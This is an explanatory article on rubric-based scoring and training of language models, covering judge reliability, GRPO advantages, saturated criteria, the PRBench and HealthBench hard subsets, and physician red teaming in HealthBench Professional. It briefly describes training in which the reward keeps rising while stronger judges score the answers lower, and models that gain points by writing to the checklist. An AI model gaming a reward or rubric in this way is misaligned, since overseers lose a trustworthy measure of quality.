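# Keeping expert-written rubrics demanding as models improve, through harder prompts and revised criteria

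## How a rubric rewards a model and how it stops separating good answers

In work on language models, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to one particular prompt. Each criterion is a checkable statement about the answer, and a second language model, the judge, usually marks it met or not met. People use rubrics for tasks with no single right answer, such as giving legal advice or replying to a worried patient. Benchmarks use rubric scores to report how good a model's answers are. Training runs use the same scores as rewards and adjust the model, called the policy during training, toward answers that score higher. Both uses work less well as models improve. A strong model may consistently meet every criterion in a rubric that a weak model half fails, and the rubric then gives good and better answers the same score.

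### Who writes the criteria, and how a judge applies them

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, a benchmark of open-ended questions in law and finance. The lawyers hold a law degree, and the finance contributors have a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience. Whoever writes a question also writes its rubric of 10 to 30 criteria and gives each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. A weight of 8 or more marks something an answer fails without, while a weight of 1 to 3 marks something nice to have. In one finance task, about keeping a liquidity ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock, an answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical early-warning triggers and 7 for explaining what a collateral upgrade is. Negative weights apply to things a good answer would leave out,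 such as a discussion of Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant to the question.

The writers' rules also require each criterion to test one thing, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. Together, the criteria should cover every aspect of a perfect response. Other experts reviewed the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the criteria are sound, but weaker evidence that they are complete. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that no rubric written in advance can realistically anticipate every good or bad pattern in the answers.

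The best-known set of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and involved 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, reprints the judge's instructions. The judge receives the conversation and a single criterion with its points, writes a short explanation, and returns "true" only if every part of the criterion holds. For a negative criterion, "true" means the answer has the flaw, so a good answer gets "false".

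These verdicts can be wrong. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several candidate judges grade the same answers on 101 tasks, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two graders always agree. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 0.603 with the experts, who reached 0.589 with each other. So the judge is about as reliable as a second expert, but neither is very reliable. The problem can get worse in training. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained a small model on HealthBench and found that the reward kept rising while a panel of three stronger judges, counting a criterion only when all three agreed, gave the answers lower scores. A lenient judge can therefore make a rubric look as if it no longer separates good answers.

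### The score

The usual formula divides the points an answer collects by the points available:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of the positive weights only)

Negative weights count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator, so an answer loses points for a flaw but gains none for avoiding it. To get full marks, it must meet every positive criterion and have none of the flaws. A bad enough answer can score below zero. Akyürek and colleagues keep these negative scores and only prevent the average over all prompts from going below zero, whereas the version of HealthBench scoring in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero. That choice would matter in training, because all the answers raised to zero would tie.

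### From score to training signal

Rubrics began as a way to test models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, were among the first to train on them, in medicine and science. Models trained with their best variant scored up to 31% higher (relative) on HealthBench than models trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. A language model wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, but training on physician-written rubrics gave about the same result (34.8% against 35.9%). A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes how rubrics have since extended reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

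Gunjal and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as does most of the later work. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt from the current policy, scores each, and computes a relative reward, which the papers call the advantage:

relative reward = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive relative reward more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The absolute score affects training only through the relative reward.

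An illustrative question from Rezaei and colleagues asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. Suppose the rubric has five criteria, invented for this example, and the policy produces four answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the gas turns limewater milky | +10 | met | met | met | met |
| Explains that calcium carbonate forms | +7 | met | met | – | – |
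| Describes how to lead the gas into the limewater | +5 | met | – | met | – |
| Suggests a control run with ordinary air | +3 | met | – | – | met |
| Claims that a glowing splint relights in carbon dioxide | −5 | – | – | met | met |
| **Points out of 25** | | 25 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| **Score** | | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| **Relative reward** | | +1.50 | +0.30 | −0.75 | −1.05 |

The group mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.267. Training makes Answer 2 slightly more likely and the two answers with the false claim about the splint less likely.

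All four answers meet the limewater criterion, so it adds ten points to each answer's score and to the group's average, and subtracting the average cancels it. Without this criterion, the scores would be 1.00, 0.47, 0.00 and −0.13, but the relative rewards would be the same. The criterion is saturated, meaning that every answer sampled from the current policy fully meets it, so it no longer affects training. A negative criterion is saturated when no answer shows the flaw. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. *RuACT* (2026) points out that giving such a criterion more weight does not help, because a constant cancels whatever its size.

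Suppose training continues until every answer meets all four positive criteria and none makes the claim about the splint. Each answer scores 1.00, so the mean is 1.00, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the relative reward to 0 in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the gradient from the reward is then exactly zero, and that only a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model can remain, if the run uses one. The model therefore learns nothing about answering the question from the four answers and their twenty verdicts.

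The four answers can still differ in quality. Rezaei and colleagues give an example of two answers that both earn full marks for mentioning limewater. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they consider useful, and the other adds an aside about solubility in acid, which they consider clutter. In RuACT's test on medical questions, a new judge grading on a sliding scale found some difference in quality among the answers for 71% of saturated criteria. Because even a small difference counted, and the judge was again a language model rather than a physician, the figure is better evidence that such differences exist than of how much quality the criteria miss.

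Answers may also tie because the policy is writing nearly the same answer each time, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. They found that between 27% and 44% of groups tied exactly at the checkpoints of one training run. If the answers in a group are nearly identical, a sharper rubric would do little to separate them.

### Distance from full marks, and spread

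Headroom is the room a rubric leaves for a better answer to score higher than the policy's current answers. People use the word for two quantities that can vary independently. The first is the distance from full marks, or 1 minus the average score. A benchmark needs this kind of headroom because a model that already averages 0.98 cannot show much improvement. The second is the spread of scores among the policy's own answers to one prompt, which is the only signal GRPO learns from. Tian and colleagues measure the two separately, and the limewater example shows why this is necessary.

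Suppose the rubric that gave all four answers a perfect score gains a sixth criterion, worth 5 points, for warning that sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If no answer includes the warning, each now scores 25 out of 30, or 0.83. The distance from a perfect score rises from 0 to 0.17, which would please a benchmark's owner. But the spread between the answers is still zero, so the harder rubric still gives the policy no training signal.

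RuACT found that, while a small model trained on medical questions, 35.69% of cases involved saturated criteria and another 25.19% involved criteria that every answer in the group failed. The model was capable of meeting many of the failed criteria. For 100 such criteria, writing the criterion into the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%. Without that prompt, the model almost never produced such answers, and GRPO cannot reinforce answers the model doesn't sample.

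The reverse case looks like this. Three of the four answers earn full marks on the original five criteria and the last one forgets the control run, scoring 0.88. The average is 0.97, so a benchmark has almost nothing left to measure. But the standard deviation is only 0.052, and dividing by it turns the small gap into relative rewards of +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the one. That is a heavier penalty than any in the first table, where two answers stated a falsehood. (At exactly full marks the case cannot arise, since an average of 1.00 leaves no room for differences.)

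A signal like that may not be worth having, since one mistaken verdict by the judge would produce the same −1.73. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tried a crude repair in a training experiment on a small model, adding invented zero scores to groups in which every answer had succeeded. This restored the relative rewards, but they did not distinguish one successful answer from another, and every version of the method did worse than ordinary GRPO. Training therefore needs a spread of scores within each group, but that spread has to reflect meaningful differences between the answers.

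### Three remedies

The simplest way to make an existing set of prompts and rubrics harder is to keep only the items on which a chosen group of models scored lowest, known as the hard subset. Akyürek and colleagues did this for their benchmark by ranking the questions by average score across all the models they tested and keeping the lower half. This takes little work because nobody has to write new questions or criteria, and it leaves those models more room to improve. However, the remaining questions may not separate a policy's answers from one another. If all the answers to a question fail in the same way, they get the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from them even though the question is hard. Keeping only the hardest items also changes the mix of tasks, an effect known as selection skew.

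In adversarial prompt collection, people, often experts in the field, write new prompts that current models answer badly. Fierce Healthcare reports that HealthBench's conversations came from both human adversarial testing and synthetic generation, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Collecting new prompts is much more expensive than sorting an old set because each one needs its own rubric. The prompts are also written to be hard for current models, which people may no longer care about a year later.

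Hard subsets and adversarial collection change the prompts, while criterion revision keeps the prompts and changes the standard for a good answer. An expert or a language model reads the answers models now give, then adds, sharpens or replaces criteria so that the rubric separates answers it used to score the same. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that a rubric can easily leave an excellent answer tied with a merely great one. They show a language model the two best-scoring answers and have it write criteria that separate them. Rezaei and colleagues compare answers from the policy with answers from an earlier version of it, and Tian and colleagues replace only criteria that have saturated. All three are training experiments, and they revise rubrics that would otherwise stay fixed throughout training.

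Revising criteria targets the spread in scores more directly than changing prompts does, because it starts from differences between actual answers. Unlike sorting an old set of prompts, it also risks introducing a wrong criterion. For example, Rezaei and colleagues would like to see an answer rewarded for remarking that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. This criterion separates the two answers, but a chemist would strike it out because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

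## PRBench Hard and HealthBench Hard: keeping only the items models score worst on

PRBench and HealthBench each include a hard subset, made only by selecting the items models score worst on. Both benchmarks are tests of finished models, not training experiments.

### How the two subsets came about

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published PRBench in November 2025. It has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, with 19,356 criteria. The tasks were written by 182 professionals, who drew on their own work and on what clients ask them, and about 30% are multi-turn conversations. For the Hard subset, Akyürek and colleagues kept the 300 finance tasks and 250 law tasks on which 20 chat models had the lowest average scores. Because they ranked each field separately, the Hard subset has the same proportions of finance and law as the full set, though the proportions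 of the 13 finance topics and 12 law topics may differ.

OpenAI had released HealthBench six months earlier with a hard subset that kept a smaller share of the full set, 1,000 of 5,000 conversations. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) describe the subset in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* as examples with low mean scores. OpenAI's o3 led the full set at launch with 0.60, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 0.54, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

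| Set | Items | Best score at launch | Distance from full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench finance, full | 600 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PRBench finance, Hard | 300 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| PRBench law, full | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PRBench law, Hard | 250 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| HealthBench, full | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| HealthBench, Hard | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

So sorting added 0.12 of headroom in finance, 0.13 in law and 0.28 in health.

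PRBench didn't really need a hard subset yet. GPT-5 Pro, which had the best score in every PRBench row, averaged 2 × 0.51 − 0.39 = 0.63 on the easier half of the finance tasks and 2 × 0.50 − 0.37 = 0.63 on the easier half of the law tasks, so even there the best model missed more than a third of the points. The same kind of calculation gives o3 about 0.67 on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations.

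### The price in precision

A smaller set gives a noisier average. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving a set widens the margin by a factor of 1.41, and keeping a fifth of it widens the margin by 2.24. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is a guess but a reasonable one for scores that mostly fall between 0 and 1. Then

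95% margin on the average difference = 1.96 × 0.20 ÷ √(number of items)

In law, the margin of error is ±0.018 on the full set and ±0.025 on the Hard subset. It rises from ±0.016 to ±0.023 in finance, and from ±0.006 to ±0.012 on HealthBench. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the public leaderboard for the law tasks, lists GPT-5 Pro at 0.37 and GPT-5 at 0.36 as the best two models on law Hard at launch. The 0.01 difference between them is well within the margin of error.

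Published intervals can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 48.96 ± 0.03 on the full law set. An interval that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when someone reruns the same 500 questions.

*DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over rules that doesn't use rubrics, shows how wide margins of error can get on a small hard set. GPT-4.1 scored 23.7% on one of its numerical tasks, with an interval of about 11% to 37%. The benchmark includes such a set partly because averages over thousands of items take a lot of compute to produce and can hide meaningful differences.

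A hard subset could make up for its wider margin of error by spreading the models further apart, but in law it barely did. GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.5 points on the full set and 8.0 on Hard, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 8.1 to 8.3. The Hard figures come from a single run. Because the gaps grew by only a few percent while the margin of error grew by 41%, the full set distinguishes these models better. Scale AI writes that performance gaps widen on the Hard subsets, but its example, a cluster of law scores between 0.25 and 0.28, shows gaps narrowing.

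HealthBench Hard does better at separating models. In OpenAI's results for its open-weight gpt-oss models, o3's lead over o4-mini grows from 9.7 points on the full set to 14.1 on Hard, and its lead over o1 grows from 18.0 to 23.7. These larger gaps still don't make up for a margin of error 2.24 times as wide. But the number of items needed to detect a gap falls with the square of the gap, so each Hard conversation is roughly twice as informative as an average one, which is a good reason to use the subset when judging is expensive.

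A hard subset leaves strong models more room to improve, but it can fail to distinguish between weak ones. GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full HealthBench and 0.0 on HealthBench Hard. HealthBench counts an average below zero as zero, a rule PRBench adopted, so GPT-4o's real average may be negative, and any weaker model would also score 0.0.

### Scores since launch

The headroom regained with a Hard subset can reasonably be considered gone once the best score on that subset reaches the best full-set score at launch, which was 0.60 for HealthBench and 0.50 for PRBench law.

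In three months, OpenAI's models closed about half of the 28.2-point gap between o3's scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from August of that year, gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 a score of 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, 14.6 points above o3's 31.6%. Oddly, OpenAI's newer models scored lower. The later rows below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

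| Model | Score on HealthBench Hard | Adjusted for length | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 46.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 2,289 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 33.1 | 1,751 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 36.6 | 1,697 |

Answer length may explain much of this. Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 3.92 points on the Hard subset. At that rate, length alone would account for GPT-5's 12-point lead over Astra if GPT-5's answers were about 1,500 characters longer on average. That seems possible, but a change in the test setup could also produce such a gap. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench numbers on September 22 because of a misconfiguration.

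*ConRub-Med* (2026) used rubric rewards to train a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and raised its HealthBench Hard score from about 6% to 39.0%. That is above Astra's unadjusted 34.2%, although the two evaluations may differ in their details. The small model is unlikely to give better medical advice than Astra, so a score in the thirties probably depends a good deal on how closely a model has learned to write for this kind of checklist.

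Nearly two thirds of the points on HealthBench Hard remain unearned. But OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", meaning a level above which differences in score mostly reflect grading errors. It found the older HealthBench variants less informative than HealthBench Professional, a newer set of clinicians' tasks. If the Hard subset is also near such a ceiling, better answers couldn't earn most of the missing points.

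There is some evidence against this reading. Before any length adjustment, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.1 points on Hard and by only 1.3 on the full set. The gap is 2.4 times as large on Hard and the margin of error is 2.24 times as wide, so the 1,000 Hard conversations now distinguish these two frontier models about as well as all 5,000 do. This is what a hard subset is meant to do, but that result took more than a year to arrive, and one pair of models is limited evidence.

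For PRBench, the later scores mostly cover the full set. As of autumn 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads Scale Labs' law leaderboard with 61.6, compared with 49.9 for GPT-5 Pro, the best model at launch in November 2025. The leaderboard's text still gives the launch figures for Hard. The launch models scored 11 to 13 points lower on law Hard than on the full set. If the gap is the same for Muse Spark 1.3, it would score about 50 on Hard, roughly what GPT-5 Pro scored on the full set at launch. By this estimate, the headroom that Hard restored in law lasted a little under a year.

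But the estimate depends on Meta's models. Without them, the leader is Claude Fable 5 at 52.6, less than three points above GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra is no better than GPT-5, at 48.4. Other developers' models have improved slowly on this benchmark, and for them, most of the headroom added by keeping only the lowest-scoring law items probably remains.

Scores on the Hard subsets are consistent with that but hard to compare. With web search, o3 scored 0.398 on law Hard at launch, above the best score without tools. *PoTRE* (2026) runs several differently instructed agents and combines their reasoning. On finance Hard, this raised a DeepSeek model's score from 0.305 with the best single agent to 0.350, below the 0.39 GPT-5 Pro had at launch. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of models for national use, includes law Hard among its tests but raises each negative answer score to zero.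 This gives a higher score than PRBench's own rule whenever any answer scores below zero.

### How much of the drop is luck

Some of the headroom may not be real. A task can have a low average score because it is hard, because the models happened to write poor answers, or because the judge made a few harsh mistakes, and selecting the lowest averages picks up all three kinds of task. If the published scores come from the same runs used to select the items, they include this bad luck and make the subset look harder than it is. Scores then tend to rise on a fresh run, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

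Suppose the true scores of the items in a set follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then spread more widely than the true ones:

standard deviation of measured scores = √(15² + 10²) = 18.0

The lower half of a bell curve averages 0.798 standard deviations below the middle, so the hard subset will show a mean of

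50 − 0.798 × 18.0 = 35.6

But only 225 ÷ 325, or 69%, of the variance in the measured scores comes from real differences between items. The true mean of the selected items is therefore

50 − 0.69 × 14.4 = 40.0

Models score 14.4 points lower on the subset than on the full set, but rerunning the same models on the same items would shrink the gap to 10.0 points, the real difference in difficulty.

Ranking items by the average score of several models reduces the problem, because the noise in their scores partly cancels. The table keeps the same numbers but applies the noise of 10 to each model separately.

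| Models averaged for the ranking | Mean the lower half shows | Mean on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| 20 | 37.9 | 38.2 |

PRBench used 20 models and ran each evaluation three times, so this kind of luck probably explains very little of its drop. Akyürek and colleagues' comparison of models with and without web search provides a small check. A single run of GPT-5 without search scored 0.394 on finance Hard and 0.377 on law Hard, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 in the main results. If this was a fresh run, the items were almost as hard for GPT-5 when rerun.

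Averaging can't remove an error that affects every model alike. When a criterion is wrong, or the judge regularly misreads it, all 20 models lose the same points. The task then looks hard, even on a rerun. A hard subset therefore tends to collect flawed items along with the difficult ones.

### The handicap of the selecting models

The same arithmetic describes a bias between models. Suppose the 10 points reflect lasting weaknesses peculiar to each model rather than luck. The selecting models then get the same low scores on a rerun. An equally good model that took no part in the selection gets the score in the right-hand column, because its own weaknesses didn't affect which items stayed. If a single model does the selecting, an equally good model appears 4.4 points better.

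PRBench has an example of how this could happen. On criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 only 0.16. Grok-4's low scores bring down the average for those tasks and make them more likely to end up in the Hard subset, which tilts the subset toward Grok-4's weaknesses. Selecting tasks by GPT-5's scores would have left many of them out.

In the example, the handicap is only about 0.3 points with 20 unrelated models, but real models are related. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 probably share many weaknesses, so a group of 20 with several models from one company behaves like a smaller group. A new model from that company may also have part of the handicap.

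OpenAI's HealthBench scores allow a rough test of whether the Hard subset disadvantages the models used to select it, because the gpt-oss models came out after the subset existed. The test assumes that o1 and o3 were among the models OpenAI used for the ranking. The smaller gpt-oss model was 0.7 points ahead of o1 on the full set and 2.9 ahead on Hard. The larger one was 2.2 points behind o3 on the full set and 1.6 behind on Hard. Both gpt-oss models did slightly better on Hard than their full-set scores would suggest, as one would expect from such an effect, but differences of 2.2 and 0.6 points could easily have other causes.

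The handicap is more serious when only a few models are used to select the items. Ismail and colleagues wrote five clinical tasks for another benchmark and kept a task only if three models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) averaged below 0.60 on it. They then reported an average score of 0.41 for the same three models. That score is low partly because of the selection rule, and a fourth model might score higher. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and treat the differences between the models as descriptive only.

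OpenAI makes a similar point about a jailbreak test in the Astra card. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse less often than Astra on this test, and OpenAI considers this expected because attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models.

The owner of a benchmark can easily remove this handicap by ranking the items with one group of models and comparing only models outside that group. Another way is to repeat the ranking for each model in the group with that model left out, though each model then faces a slightly different subset, which is awkward for a leaderboard. Using fresh runs for the published scores would remove the part of the handicap due to bad luck, but not the part due to a model's lasting weaknesses.

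### What sorting cannot add

A hard subset contains only prompts and criteria from the full set, so anyone with the item-by-item results on the full set can compute the Hard score without running a model again. Selecting the subset changes only the average, by giving the easier items a weight of zero. Two answers that tied in the full set still tie in the Hard subset. Saturated criteria also remain if they belong to a task that models otherwise do badly on.

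People ask the easier questions too. PRBench's writers aimed for questions that professionals and their clients care about, and a model's score on the harder half is a poor guide to how it will do on the full set. OpenAI builds some safety tests from cases its models handled badly, and it similarly warns that the error rates on those tests don't represent average use.

The sorting also can't be repeated for long. A second halving of the law tasks would leave 125 and widen the margin in the earlier example to ±0.035, twice that of the full set. A third would leave about 60, few enough for a handful of flawed rubrics to change the result, so by then someone would have to write new questions.

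## HealthBench Professional: doctors trying to make the model fail

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of what clinicians ask a chatbot at work. It uses new conversations that physicians held with OpenAI's model. In about a third of them, the physician was red teaming, which means deliberately trying to expose the model's weaknesses. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Like the two Hard subsets, HealthBench Professional tests finished models and is not a training experiment.

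### From 15,079 conversations to 525

OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate conversations, about one in 29. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) ran all 525 through a medical system sold by their company, TietAI, and report the set's make-up in *MDIA*.

| Division | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Intent | 334 good-faith, 191 red teaming |
| Difficulty | 256 typical, 269 difficult |
| Kind of work | 236 consultations, 147 medical research, 142 writing and documentation |
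| Form | 410 with one user message, 115 with follow-up messages |

Some follow-ups are simple, such as asking for a table of permitted foods after asking what the FODMAP diet is. Other requests contain a trap. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe a request to translate advice that a patient with diarrhoea and a fever should take loperamide. Loperamide is unsafe in feverish, infectious diarrhoea, so a faithful translation without a warning could harm the patient.

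Red teaming made the pool harder, and OpenAI's selection then made the benchmark harder than the pool. The selection over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. These may be the 269 tasks labeled "difficult", which make up 51.2% of the benchmark. In that case, they made up 14.6% of the pool (51.2 ÷ 3.5) if the factor compares shares, or 23.1% if it compares the ratio of difficult to typical conversations.

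Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases, so one doctor's mistake is less likely to survive than it would be with a single author. Scoring uses the usual formula but deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters a response runs beyond 2,000, less than half the rate OpenAI applies on HealthBench Hard.

### Scores at launch and since

| Who answered | Developer | Score |
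|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | – | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, in the top row, is a product that adds a search of peer-reviewed sources and other tools to GPT-5.4, so its score of 59.0 isn't comparable with the scores of models without added tools. The best of those models fell 52 points short of the maximum score.

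The scores in the middle of the table are too close to rank with much confidence. Cruz and Rey-Blanco resampled the tasks to estimate the uncertainty of their own system's score, and got a standard error of about 2.3 points, or a 95% margin of about ±4.5. The margin on the difference between two models may be smaller, because models answering the same tasks share some of that noise. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are only 2.2 points apart on a test of just 525 tasks.

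TietAI's system scored 62.7 in May when graded by GPT-5.4, the judge OpenAI uses. Its main reasoning model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 43.8 on its own. The system also routes questions to specialist prompts, checks drugs against the patient's condition, searches medical sources and trims long replies, which may account for much of the 19-point difference. TietAI was testing its own product, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco themselves treat its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians as too small to distinguish from noise.

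Newer models have since done about as well without such help. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran 22 models on the benchmark in autumn 2026, eight times per task, and reports scores by kind of work. The last column below estimates the overall score by weighting each kind of work by its approximate number of tasks, including two small categories not shown in the table. The estimate could be off by a point or two.

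| Model | Treatment planning | Research and teaching | Assessment and diagnosis | Overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.3 | 38.8 | 47.9 | 39 |

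On these estimates, the best score by a model working alone rose by about 16 points in seven months, cutting the distance from full marks by nearly a third, from 52 points to about 36. Some of the rise may come from different settings, since *InclusionMed* ran most models at high reasoning effort.

The remaining headroom is useful because models' scores on the benchmark still differ. *InclusionMed* tested eight models of very different strength on eight candidate benchmarks and dropped any benchmark on which their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. HealthBench Professional passed this test, but the original HealthBench did not. This is the best outside evidence that the new set restored a spread in scores that the old one had lost.

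Harder conversations may not explain all of the spread between models, because the length deduction can also widen it. Before any deduction, Qwen3.8 Max met 74.7% of the completeness criteria (by weight) and Astra met 73.9%, yet Qwen's overall score is about 25 points lower. Length alone would explain that gap only if Qwen wrote about 8,500 more characters per reply than Astra, which seems unlikely. Qwen also did worse on accuracy (65.1% to Astra's 75.6%) and safety (64.8% to 81.7%). Length probably explains some of the spread, but less than real differences in quality do.

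Models have the most room to improve in medical calculation and in safety and ethics. Across the ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed*, the median scores in these areas were 47.0 and 48.8, compared with 69.1 for communicating with patients. Of the six kinds of expertise, safety and ethics also had the widest range of scores, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for Astra.

### More headroom than the doctors used

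The physicians' score of 43.7 looks odd at first because they had unlimited time and web access, yet lost more than half the points on rubrics that other physicians had written.

One reason is that a rubric combines what several doctors want in an ideal reply, while each reply comes from one doctor. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and every physician agrees with all ten but would think of only five unprompted. Each physician's reply would score 50, even if it contained no mistakes. Short replies also scored lower in TietAI's runs, averaging 0.47 for those under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. A doctor who gives a colleague good advice in three sentences may therefore earn few points.

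Some criteria are also very specific. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attributed 62.8% of the tasks on which their system scored zero to missing knowledge. Their examples of what the rubrics required include the Surgical Apgar score and a 2004 meta-analysis of tube feeding by Marik and Zaloga. It is fair to call the Apgar score a knowledge gap, but many good doctors would answer a question about tube feeding without naming that meta-analysis. Some of the remaining room for improvement may therefore depend on citing the same papers the rubric writers had read.

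Separate evidence suggests that models have overtaken the physicians on more than checklist points. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI wrote replies to representative health conversations. A second panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness, and found that it missed fewer red flags. OpenAI ran the study itself, and raters may favour fluent, thorough replies, but the comparison didn't depend on a rubric fixed in advance.

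A score above 43.7 may therefore reflect better answers, but it doesn't by itself show that a model is a better doctor. It does show that replies can score higher on the physicians' rubrics than the physicians' own replies did. This would matter for training, because a model that learned to imitate the physicians' replies would be aiming for about 44 points, while a model rewarded on their rubrics could keep improving past that. It is unclear how far, since nobody has shown that a reply of about 2,000 characters can earn full marks on most of these tasks.

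### Undoing the enrichment

A benchmark with extra difficult tasks gives lower scores than the pool it came from. Suppose difficult cases are 10% of the pool and 35% of the benchmark, and a model scores 30 on them and 70 on the rest:

benchmark score = 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 70 = 56

pool score = 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 70 = 66

The gap between benchmark and pool scores varies by model, so a reader can't estimate a model's pool score by adding 10 points to its benchmark score. A second model that scores 50 on difficult cases and 59.2 on the rest also gets 56 on the benchmark, but it gets only 58.3 on the pool, nearly 8 points below the first model.

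Cruz and Rey-Blanco report real scores that can be used in the same calculation. The scores are for two versions of their system on difficult and typical tasks, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The last two columns use the two possible readings of OpenAI's factor of 3.5.

| Version | Difficult | Typical | Benchmark | Pool, 14.6% difficult | Pool, 23.1% difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
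| 1.0.40 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 |
| 1.0.50 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 71.1 |

The update raised the benchmark score by 1.7 points and lowered both estimates of the pool score. All of these changes are within the noise, so they don't show that the update made the system worse for typical use. But they illustrate how the same change can raise the score on an enriched benchmark and lower it on a plain sample of the pool. A developer who cares mostly about rare, hard cases may well prefer the newer version.

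To undo the enrichment in any model's score, a reader needs the difficulty label of each task, the share of difficult conversations in the pool, and the model's average on each group. Scores for every task would be better than averages, because the reader could also calculate a margin of error. If difficult conversations make up 14.6% of the pool, the 256 typical tasks get 85% of the weight, and reweighting makes the margin about 24% wider than on the benchmark as it stands, assuming scores vary equally in both groups.

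The benchmark and its data are public, so anyone can run a new model and do this. It's harder for the systems in OpenAI's launch table because, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco complain, OpenAI published neither the individual replies nor confidence intervals.

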